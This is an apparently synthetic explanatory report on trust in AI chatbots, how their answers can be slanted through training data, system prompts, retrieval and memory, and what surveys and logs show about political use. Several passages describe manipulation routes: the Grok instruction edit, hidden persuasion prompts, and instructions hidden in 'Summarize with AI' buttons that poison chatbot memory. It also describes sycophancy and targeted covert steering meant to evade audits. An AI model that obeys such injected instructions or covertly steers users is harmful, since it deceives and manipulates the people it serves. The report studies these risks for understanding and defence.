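# Public trust in AI chatbots and their use for propaganda and social control

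## How a chatbot can carry an agenda, and how researchers test for it

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed the same day, but a subtler change might have gone unnoticed. That leaves open who can bias a chatbot's answers and whether such bias would change what the public believes or does.

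A chatbot is a conversational assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google each have more than 900 million monthly users. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) identifies two ways chatbots differ from newspapers and broadcasters. They answer each person separately, usually in private, and they can adjust the answer to what that person has already disclosed. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same political question can get different replies without seeing each other's.

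### Where an answer takes shape

The earliest influence is the training text. A developer collects a vast amount of writing, much of it from the web, and the model adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that writing well. In the process, it picks up political opinions as well as grammar. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open models and found between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those in the models' answers (0.88, where 1 is the maximum). This doesn't prove that the text caused the answers, and the three models are small compared with commercial ones, whose developers don't publish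 their training data.

The developer chooses the training datasets but doesn't write them, so anyone who publishes enough on the open web has a way to influence a chatbot's answers. This is slow, because new text has no effect until somebody trains a model on it. Waight, Yang and colleagues find in *State media control influences large language models* that governments with a controlled press already shape answers this way, perhaps without meaning to.

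After this stage, a model only continues text. If asked for the capital of France, it may well reply with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on thousands of prompts paired with good responses. Then the model writes several answers to the same prompt, raters rank them from best to worst, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that ranked high. Someone has to tell the raters what a good answer about abortion looks like, and those instructions reflect the company's political judgement, even if nobody there thinks of it as political. Part of the resulting bias is accidental. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models learn to agree with the user, a habit researchers call sycophancy.

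Developers have most of the control over post-training. A government can influence it through regulation, as China's can with DeepSeek. If a company lets people download its model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain a copy.

The system prompt is much quicker to change because editing it requires no retraining. It is a set of standing instructions that the provider gives the chatbot and that users normally don't see. The Grok edit was made at 3:15 one morning. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of any developer who builds an app on the model, then the user's. OpenAI acknowledges there that users may not be aware of the higher-ranked instructions. A shop, a political party or a ministry that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model can therefore give it instructions that users don't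 see, within OpenAI's limits.

Outsiders normally have no access to a chatbot's system prompt, but a single insider may be able to change it. xAI started publishing Grok's prompts after saying that somebody had circumvented its review process. By November 2025 Anthropic was also publishing prompts for Claude, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

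Many chatbots also search the web while they answer (called retrieval), which is probably the easiest way for an outsider to influence what they say. The provider decides how the search works and which sources to favour, but anybody can put up a page. American campaigns have noticed this. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes how the progressive group Run for Something wanted to know what ChatGPT was telling people about its 400-odd endorsed candidates and ended up with a tool that shows campaigns what chatbots say and leave out. It is less clear whether campaigns can do much with that knowledge, since the news outlet NOTUS reports that even experts don't know exactly how to shape the answers. OpenAI's rulebook gives retrieved text no authority, so the model should ignore an order hidden in a web page, but it can still use a slanted page as evidence.

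The parts of a chatbot product outside the model can also carry an agenda. A filter can block a question before it reaches the model, or alter an answer before the user sees it. Suggested questions affect what people talk about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave a test chatbot hidden instructions to argue about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to that chatbot had encountered the topic. The researchers then added conversation starters about money and an economics story in the daily digest, and three weeks later the share had risen to 60%.

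Outsiders can also alter a chatbot's memory, meaning what it retains about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sent the user's chatbot an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These companies were promoting products, but the technique could also be used for non-commercial purposes.

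Finally, advertising brings in outsiders who pay, and it gives the provider its own motive to slant answers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue, and never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It adds that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory.

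Developers disclose only some of what they do, and Timoneda notes that an observer usually can't tell which step produced a given answer. Chatbot output normally varies. When Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck suspected a hard-coded instruction, but a subtler bias would not cause such repetition.

### What counts as influence

Trust is a person's stated belief that a chatbot is accurate, fair or acting in their interest. Reliance is acting on its answer without checking. A student in a hurry may copy from a chatbot they distrust, while a devoted user may still look up every date. The amount people use a chatbot therefore measures neither trust nor reliance. Velez and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust on a five-point scale and separately counted their messages. But they also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations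 a week, so sending messages didn't necessarily show trust, and the count didn't show who checked the answers.

Persuasion is a measured change in someone's attitude or behaviour caused by a message, honest or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human. The lie made no detectable difference to how much participants' attitudes changed (the estimated difference was 0.00 points on a five-point scale). Measuring only attitudes would therefore not reveal that some participants had been deceived.

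Propaganda is organised communication, true or false, meant to advance a government's or group's aims. The definition includes an accurate vaccination campaign run by a health ministry but excludes false posts by someone acting alone. Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" instead, because people call media they oppose "propaganda" to discredit it.

Social control is the use of information, censorship or surveillance by those in power to steer what a population says, believes or does. It can work without changing what people believe. Suppose everyone in a city already thinks the mayor is corrupt, but the only chatbot they can use won't tell them where Saturday's protest is. Many people miss the protest, though their opinion of the mayor hasn't changed. Or suppose the chatbot answers freely, but people think the police read the logs. Many won't ask, and the police may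 visit some of those who do. A persuasion experiment, which measures changes in belief, could find no effect in either case.

This kind of withholding occurs in real products. Urman and Makhortykh, whose work Timoneda cites, found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. We can't tell from this gap whether anyone intended it, or who, but Russian speakers got far fewer answers from the same chatbot.

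### From a slanted answer to a shift in opinion

For a chatbot to move a whole population's views, somebody has to steer it, the slanted content has to reach users, and the users have to accept it. The distinction between receiving a message and accepting it goes back to the political scientist John Zaller's work of 1992, which Chen and colleagues apply to chatbots. Once somebody is steering, the size of the result is roughly a product:

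average effect on the whole population = share reached × average effect on those reached

Chen and colleagues' figures show how much the first factor, the share of people reached, can limit a chatbot's effect. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73, or just under 0.9%, held a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If each of those conversations raised support for a policy by 5 percentage points, about what the survey experiment on college fees found a month later, average support among everyone who saw the advertisement would rise by 0.009 × 5, or about 0.045 percentage points. A company that already owns a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy its audience this way and could reach a far larger share of people, though its users would still have to discuss the topic.

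The formula is an approximation. It assumes that the content doesn't affect people who never saw it, which is wrong if those who did see it pass it on to their friends. It also counts a passing remark and a long argument the same, which introduces an error unless the average on the right-hand side comes from the same mix of exposure.

Questionnaires use different scales, so experimenters often report effects in a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers vary. If ten people rate a new tax from 0 to 10, and five answer 3 and five answer 7, the average is 5 and the SD is 2, because every answer is 2 points from the average. A message with an effect of 0.5 SD would raise the average by 1 point, to 6. An effect of 0.1 SD would raise it by only 0.2 points, to 5.2, whether all ten people moved by 0.2 points or one person moved by 2 points and the other nine didn't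 move.

Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. That was about half a point on their five-point scale, and a change of 21 percentage points in whether people backed a payment of $1,500 a month.

Their hidden instructions had a much smaller effect. The instructions raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 SD. Multiplying the two gives about 0.035 SD, close to the 0.034 SD measured across everyone assigned to that chatbot. This does not independently test the formula, since the researchers obtained the 0.068 by running the same calculation backwards. But it indicates that limited reach only roughly halved the effect. Most of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 arose because the argument had little effect on the people who received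 it.

### What each kind of study can establish

A survey can show how many people say, at one point in time, that they trust a chatbot or ask it about politics, but not whether the chatbot's answers had any effect.

A survey experiment can measure whether people accept a message, because it assigns them at random to different messages and compares their answers afterwards. It doesn't measure reach, because nearly everyone in the study receives their assigned message. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in such a study would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median guess was 14% and the range was 1% to 60%, so even specialists have only a rough idea of how much smaller the effect would be.

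A field experiment randomises people during ordinary use and measures reach and acceptance together. It is slow and expensive, and it may cover only one issue. The use may also not be entirely ordinary, since participants in Velez and colleagues' study knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

In an audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to chatbots and score the answers, without using human subjects. This can show that the answers are slanted, but not who slanted them or whether they persuaded anyone. The answers depend heavily on who seems to be asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. Each scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked about a topic such as abortion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies, with refusals counted as a result, and Timoneda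 checked the scores against human coding. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, a difference that an audit with one anonymous questioner would have missed.

Velez and colleagues expect audits to catch covert steering, since it has to show up in what the chatbot says. That seems right if the chatbot is instructed to steer every user. If it is instructed to steer only certain users, auditors would have to guess who those users are and pose as them.

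Case reports can establish that a particular episode happened, and sometimes who was behind it. They are a poor guide to how common such episodes are, because they cover only the ones somebody noticed. With Grok, xAI's admission and the public replies show that someone changed the instructions and that the text reached users, but not whether any of those users came to believe it.

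## What surveys find about trust in chatbots

Between 20% and 58% of people trust AI chatbots, depending on the survey. These results are mostly compatible, because the researchers asked different people different questions. Some asked whether people trust news from a chatbot, others whether people think a chatbot acts in their interest. Many polls that the press reports as "trust in AI" are about the companies or the government and don't cover chatbots' answers.

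### Users and everyone else

The largest survey is the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, which covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its 2026 chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, reports that 20% said they trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among people who use them and 17% among those who don't.

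We can work out from these figures roughly who counts as a user. If users make up a fraction u of the sample, then

44u + 17(1 − u) = 20

and u is about 0.11. That is close to the share of people who get news from a chatbot in a given week (10%), and well below the share who use one for anything at all. So the 44% seems to describe people who already go to chatbots for news. It probably doesn't apply to everyone who has had ChatGPT write an email.

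People who distrust chatbots have little reason to ask them for news, so users would be the more trusting group even if using a chatbot never changed anyone's mind. People may also try a chatbot, find it useful and come to trust it. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use rise together across markets, and that the link is much stronger than for social media. Its explanation is that people come across news on social media while doing something else, but deliberately choose to ask a chatbot. That seems plausible, but the survey can't show whether trust or use came first.

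The same survey answers can also support opposite headlines, depending on whether people who don't use chatbots are counted. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center between 17 and 23 February 2026. It asked whether using chatbots helps or hurts how informed people are. Of all adults, 28% said it helps, 5% said it hurts and 16% said it does neither. The other 51% don't use chatbots, so they had no experience to judge. A newspaper could accurately report that only 28% of Americans think chatbots keep them informed. Another could report, just as accurately, that most users think so, because 28% of all adults is about 57% of the 49% who use chatbots.

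Neither would measure trust exactly, since people can feel well informed by an answer they only half believe. Many users know that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, which doesn't count errors they failed to notice. Most of them came across it only occasionally, with 34% answering "sometimes" and 27% "rarely", while 19% answered "quite often" or "very often".

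### The tool, its maker and its regulator

Americans are much more pessimistic about AI in general than about what chatbots do for them. In the same February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Heavy use of chatbots is a poor sign that someone approves of the technology. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people but were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting harm to society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

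Gottfried and colleagues also found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Someone could give both answers and still trust the information ChatGPT gives them.

The answers also differ by party, and the party that was more confident in 2024 is now the less confident one. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

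| | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys, so the question about government probably measures, in part, how people feel about whoever is in office. Overall confidence in companies didn't change, but only because Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it. If these views continue to follow the presidency, supporters of whichever party is out of power would initially distrust a regulator set up to protect people from slanted chatbots.

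Outside the US, there is some evidence that people trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which sums up a year of international surveys, puts trust in chatbots at 55% and trust in AI companies at about 34%. Part of this gap may come from the wording. According to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people were asked whether they trust chatbots to act in their best interests, and whether they trust AI companies to do what is right. A person might think a company underpays its workers or copies other people's books and still think its chatbot gives them good advice.

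The gap appeared in three separate survey rounds of about 1,000 people each, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though any problem with the question's wording would have affected all three. If the gap is real, it is uncomfortable, because anyone who acts on a chatbot's answers also depends on the company behind it, whether or not they trust that company.

### The claim that 58% trust chatbots more than politicians

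The most repeated number in this field comes from the same project, whose summary of 2025 states that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) was still quoting it in August 2026. Taken literally, the statement means that each person compared the two and 58% trusted chatbots more.

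Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, a newsletter article about the fourth round of the survey, describes two separate ratings. In that round, 58% of participants said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said the same of elected officials. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same figures. The summary's comparison probably comes from merging these two ratings.

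The two percentages don't show how many people rated the chatbot higher than their representatives. Of every 100 participants, 58 trust the chatbot and 28 trust their representatives. If all 28 also trust the chatbot, then 30 people trust only the chatbot. If none of them do, then 58 people trust only the chatbot. People who trust both, or neither, might still rate the chatbot higher, so the true share is at least 30% and could be more than 58%. Finding it would require comparing each person's two answers. The ratings do show that about twice as many participants trusted chatbots as trusted elected officials.

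The 58% figure also seems high. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that 50% trust their chatbot to act in their best interest, and according to a footnote, this combines three survey rounds from March, May and August 2025. If the May round contributed the 58% and the project pooled the answers, the other two rounds averaged about 46%.

When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, 37% agreed. But even those who agree may not want AI to take over. In the survey's ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed, but only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions. Another 8.4% chose a human deciding for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand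 the issues while they decide themselves. About two thirds said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans.

Comparing chatbots with politicians also sets a low standard. Participants trusted chatbots less than family doctors and public research institutions, but about 12 percentage points more than faith and community leaders. The choice of comparison can therefore change how much authority chatbots seem to have.

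Who took part could by itself explain much of the gap between 58% and 20%. According to *Global Dialogues*, the Collective Intelligence Project finds participants through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and holds sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform where participants also respond to one another's views. The project's summary of the year calls them "a representative sample of the globe", but its account of the ninth round says that the poll is not nationally representative, and that participants need reliable internet access and tend to be urban and young, with 67% of them under 35. People who do online studies probably use chatbots more than other people do, and in the Reuters Institute's data users were more than twice as likely as non-users to trust them. The rest of the gap could easily come from the wording, since believing that a chatbot "acts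 in my best interests" is different from believing that it "gives me news I can trust".

### Differences between countries

Trust is lowest in rich English-speaking countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that the AI industry has become one of the least trusted the company tracks, but that trust is stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world. American polls, which make up much of the polling that the English-language press reports, are therefore a bad guide to how people elsewhere feel.

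International surveys differ a lot in how well they can compare countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used nationally representative samples totaling 28,333 adults in 24 countries besides the US, an average of nearly 1,200 per country. The Global Dialogues had about 1,000 participants across some 70 countries, or roughly 15 per country, which is enough for a rough picture of large regions at best. The Collective Intelligence Project found that agreement on one question, about AI's effect on personal relationships, ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. A gap that wide probably reflects some real difference, but I wouldn't put much weight on either figure.

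In its survey, Pew asked people whether they trust their own country, the European Union, the United States or China to regulate AI. This matters in practice to someone in Kenya or Brazil who uses an American or Chinese chatbot, because a foreign government has the most power over the company. But the question doesn't measure whether people trust the chatbot's answers.

In China, trust in chatbots may be linked to trust in the state. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) compares people in China who use DeepSeek, a domestic product, with those who use ChatGPT, and includes questions about how much they trust the central government. Its questions about chatbots cover more than accuracy. Respondents rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they are to share their work progress, emotional state and new ideas with the chatbot, and whether they believe it can understand their needs.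 A person could score high on these items and still doubt what the chatbot says about politics, or could believe everything it says but not share their feelings because they worry about who reads the logs. Answers about the central government also need careful interpretation, because some people will not criticise it in a survey.

### Fear of manipulation

Pollsters ask about false information and privacy more often than about deliberate attempts to steer opinion. In the August 2025 wave of the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), 44% of Americans thought AI would increase false and misleading information, and about a third thought AI would reduce it. One in three said AI does more harm than good to democracy. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become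 more secure.

Someone who fears that strangers will flood the internet with fake videos may agree with all of this without suspecting the company that runs their chatbot. Someone else may give the same answers because they worry about that company, or about a government pressuring it. To find out how many people expect a chatbot's owner to manipulate users, a pollster would have to name the owner and describe the act, such as by asking whether people think a company would change its chatbot's answers before an election.

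### Why some users call chatbots unbiased

Interviews can show how people come to trust chatbots, which survey percentages don't, but they cover very few people. For *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026), Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues interviewed 27 people from the US and 26 from India in October 2025 for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation. All 53 used a chatbot at least once a week and followed current events at least somewhat closely. The interviewers asked them to share their screens, think aloud while using a chatbot and talk through some past conversations, so the researchers could compare what people said with some of what they did.

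Most interviewees who called chatbots unbiased reasoned that a chatbot draws on many sources, so its answers must be balanced. US interviewees wanted information from across the political spectrum, and several thought a chatbot supplied it. In India, many wanted to get away from news outlets altogether, especially television. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a chapter of the study, quotes an Indian interviewee who described chatbots as "nothing but a library". An American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so couldn't be biased.

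The problem with this reasoning is that someone chooses the sources a chatbot draws on. A chatbot can also cite ten outlets and take nearly everything from one of them. Only one of the 53 interviewees raised this, an American who wanted to know what percentage of an answer came from Fox News and what percentage from CNN. Many of the Indians who turned to chatbots to escape biased media also overlooked that the models had learned largely from those media.

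In CNTI's interviews, links reassured people even when they didn't open them. Interviewees looked over the list of sources, recognised names they respected and assumed that the text matched what those sources had published. One American said that being able to double-check meant there was no need to. The Reuters Institute's figures look more encouraging, but they rely on people's own accounts of a habit that sounds responsible, a problem the Institute itself warns about, whereas CNTI's interviewers were watching the screen. Across 27 markets, 4% of all the Institute's respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, which is nearly half of the 9% who use chatbots for news.

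Interviewees usually checked an answer when a lot depended on it or when it clashed with what they already thought. One checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices matched their own thinking. This is a weak defence against slant, because people are less likely to check a slanted answer that matches their own views. Chatbots are also prone to sycophancy, which makes such answers more common.

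Well over half of the interviewees recalled getting wrong information from a chatbot at least once, but none of them had given up chatbots over it. They corrected the chatbot and carried on, though they weren't as patient with newspapers. CNTI's *Case Studies* describes one person who works in law and had caught a chatbot making up facts in that field. This person still generally trusted chatbots to give a balanced view on other subjects, where they would have been less able to notice made-up facts, but distrusted the Indian government's data on climate change.

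Some interviewees thought chatbots were less biased than other sources, while others worried about bias in them. At least one called chatbots a "black box" and suspected that they might promote products without disclosing it.

### Do users miss a left-leaning slant?

MRC Free Speech America, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, responded to these interviews by arguing that users' trust is misplaced. In its view, most AI users in the US and India believe that chatbots are unbiased and fail to notice a consistent slant to the left.

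The study does not support the word "majority". Its researchers avoided counting opinions because 53 hand-picked interviewees can't represent two countries, and the interviewees were divided. Some of the evidence for slant is also weak. On four consecutive days in December 2025, ChatGPT told the group's researchers that the activist Charlie Kirk had not been assassinated, three months after his death. The error is serious, but a model trained before September 2025 could make it regardless of its politics if it didn't search the web. The group also found that Google News, which is a news aggregator and not a chatbot, promoted left-leaning sources 70.3% of the time in December and right-leaning ones 1.3% of the time. Those figures depend on how the group classifies outlets.

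The central claim has much better evidence. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans judge the slant of the answers. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations. They compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, so a company's reputation couldn't influence the ratings.

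On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but the result is hard to attribute to Republican grievance because Democrats saw a left-leaning slant at seven of the eight companies and Republicans at all eight. One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolishing it promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. People rated the answer as left-leaning. It contained nothing false, but its choice of considerations was slanted, leaving out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime.

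Studies that test the models directly, instead of asking users for their impressions, have reached similar results. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer 46 questions from a 2022 survey of American voters, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and policing, and placed them on the same scale as the human respondents. Every model fell on the Democratic side. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Röttger and colleagues, who had models write texts about debated issues and found them closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The left-leaning training data described earlier may be part of the cause, in which case the slant could have arisen without anyone intending it.

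The critics seem to be right that the slant exists, at least in the models of 2025, several of which their makers have since replaced. Their claim that users can't recognise it is weaker, because thousands of people in both parties did recognise it when researchers showed them two answers and asked which way each one leaned. Ordinary users, though, see only one answer, and nobody asks them about its politics. The CNTI interviews suggest that many of them don't think about slant until an answer annoys them.

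*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a chatbot built to give voting advice. This comes closer to normal use, since participants talked to the chatbot and then judged it. Only 9.9% felt that it showed certain parties somewhat more positively, and 1.6% felt that it strongly favoured some. The designers made this chatbot specifically to help voters compare parties, so it may have had little slant, but we can't rule out that participants missed one.

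"Left-leaning" is also too simple a description. People in the Stanford study rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's, even though xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output. In the test based on the voter survey, the Grok models were on average the most conservative. Both results can be true, because a model may lean differently when it picks an option on a questionnaire than when it writes a paragraph. Ranking companies by politics from a single test is therefore risky. Google's models, which people rated as the most neutral along with DeepSeek's, might also look different under another method.

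Other tasks produce patterns that don't fit a left-right scale. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* also summarises work by Lerner and Yvon, who had models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speakers from the traditional parties of left and right better than those from the radical left, the far right and the Greens. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify news articles, and the models often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. A person who mistakes left-wing views for the centre would probably make the opposite mistake and see neutral articles as right-wing.

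Hall points out that the main weakness of relying on users' ratings is that users may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased. This matters less for the study's 30 questions, which mostly concerned conflicts of values, than it would for a question about vaccine safety or the result of an election. The study also found that perceived slant is easy to change. When researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. The effect was largest among Republicans. The answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and one from a Google model set out strong arguments for and against the death penalty. A provider could put such an instruction in its system prompt, but it could also tell the model to sound just as balanced while leaving out an argument the provider's owner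 dislikes.

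## How often people take political questions to chatbots

A slanted answer about the death penalty can only influence people who see it, whether or not they asked. Surveys and usage logs give different pictures of how often people ask chatbots about politics, and much of the gap arises because surveys count people while logs count conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, puts the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask. In a week of logs from September 2026, about one in 200 US conversations with Claude was about elections or voting.

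### What people report

In an early study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of 4 July 2024. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025) reports that 32% of the 1,024 who used chatbots said they had used one before the election to research current affairs or political issues. That is about 328 people, or 13% of the whole sample.

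The institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, describes these people as having looked for information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". That seems too strong, because the category in the results is "UK current affairs or political issues", which would include a question about a rail strike from someone who had already decided how to vote. The survey also asked where people had got political information over the previous four weeks, and only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about the strike once could easily say yes to the first question and not think of chatbots when answering the second.

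In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered US voters how they would learn about that year's candidates. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, and 58% said they were very unlikely to. News articles (68%) and conversations with friends, family or colleagues (62%) were more popular.

That 15% is close to the figure in an older poll. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) found that 14% of adults were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the next presidential election. Most Americans had heard little about AI at the time. The two polls covered different groups and used different wording, so they can't establish that the share stayed the same. Still, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33%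 in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and there is no sign of a similar rise in the share who plan to ask them about candidates.

Plans are also a poor guide to what people do. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. The local news site Fingerlakes1 reports in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that checking facts and looking up candidates' positions were among the most common purposes. The 40% at the top of the Princeton range comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Both estimates concern the same midterms, so most of the fivefold gap probably comes from differences in the questions and samples. For example, "AI" is broader than "chatbot", and some people may count search engine summaries as AI.

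Survey questions about news produce figures in between. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% of US adults ever get news from chatbots, and the Reuters Institute found that 10% of respondents across 48 markets do so weekly. News includes sports, so neither figure measures political use.

### What the logs record

Anthropic has published counts of political conversations with Claude in *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, the newsletter Free Systems calculated another count from Anthropic's public data.

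| Period | Conversations covered | Subject | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | All Claude products | Elections | under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the November 2024 vote | All Claude products | Elections | just over 1% |
| April and May 2026 | Claude, US | Mainly politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| 21–27 September 2026 | Claude.ai, US | Any mention of politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
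| | | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| | | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day, 3 November 2026 | Claude.ai, US | Any mention of politics | about 10% |
| | | Elections or voting | over 5% |

The measured share of political conversations depends heavily on how politics is defined. The share was about 0.5% in spring and 5.75% in September, but the two counts used different definitions, so they don't show that political use grew more than tenfold over the summer. The spring data sorted conversations by their main subject, and politics ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The September count included any conversation that touched on politics, even academic research or help with government services. If a student asked Claude to improve an essay on housing policy, the conversation would probably be classed as homework in the spring data, but it would be included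 as politics in the September count.

The September figures come from a random sample of 250,000 conversations. About 1,275 of them concerned elections or voting, and at most about 25 asked for a voting recommendation. The latter figure is 0.01% of the sample, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) gives as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, so the actual number may be lower.

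Anthropic has an interest in reporting that few people ask its chatbot how to vote, but the spring data are a partial check on its figure. Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and nearly half ended in an explanation. Politics made up about 0.5% of all conversations, so about 0.015% of the total were political conversations that ended in advice or a recommendation, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

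Political conversations also become more common around elections. In the eight states that held primaries in May and had enough political conversations for Free Systems to compare, the political share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May. It barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that the primaries raised the share by about 20%. That may be too low, because Google searches about primaries were already rising in the eight states in April. The general election had a much bigger effect, at least on election day, when the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times its late-September level.

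All of these figures describe Claude, which only 6% of US adults use, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. The most common requests to Claude in the US concern business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business. People who mostly use ChatGPT at home may ask about politics at a different rate. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists typical questions, such as how to register and where to vote, but doesn't give their share of conversations, so there is no comparable figure for ChatGPT.

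### From conversations to people

If 1,000 people each had 50 conversations with a chatbot during an election season, they would have 50,000 conversations in total. At September's rate of 0.51%, 255 of those would concern elections or voting.

How many people have asked about the election depends on how those 255 are spread out. If nobody asks twice, 255 people have asked, or 25.5% of users. If everyone who is interested has ten such conversations, only about 26 people have asked, or 2.6%. We can also assume that every conversation is equally likely to be about the election, whoever is having it. Then the share of users who ask at least once is

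1 − (1 − 0.0051)^50 ≈ 0.23

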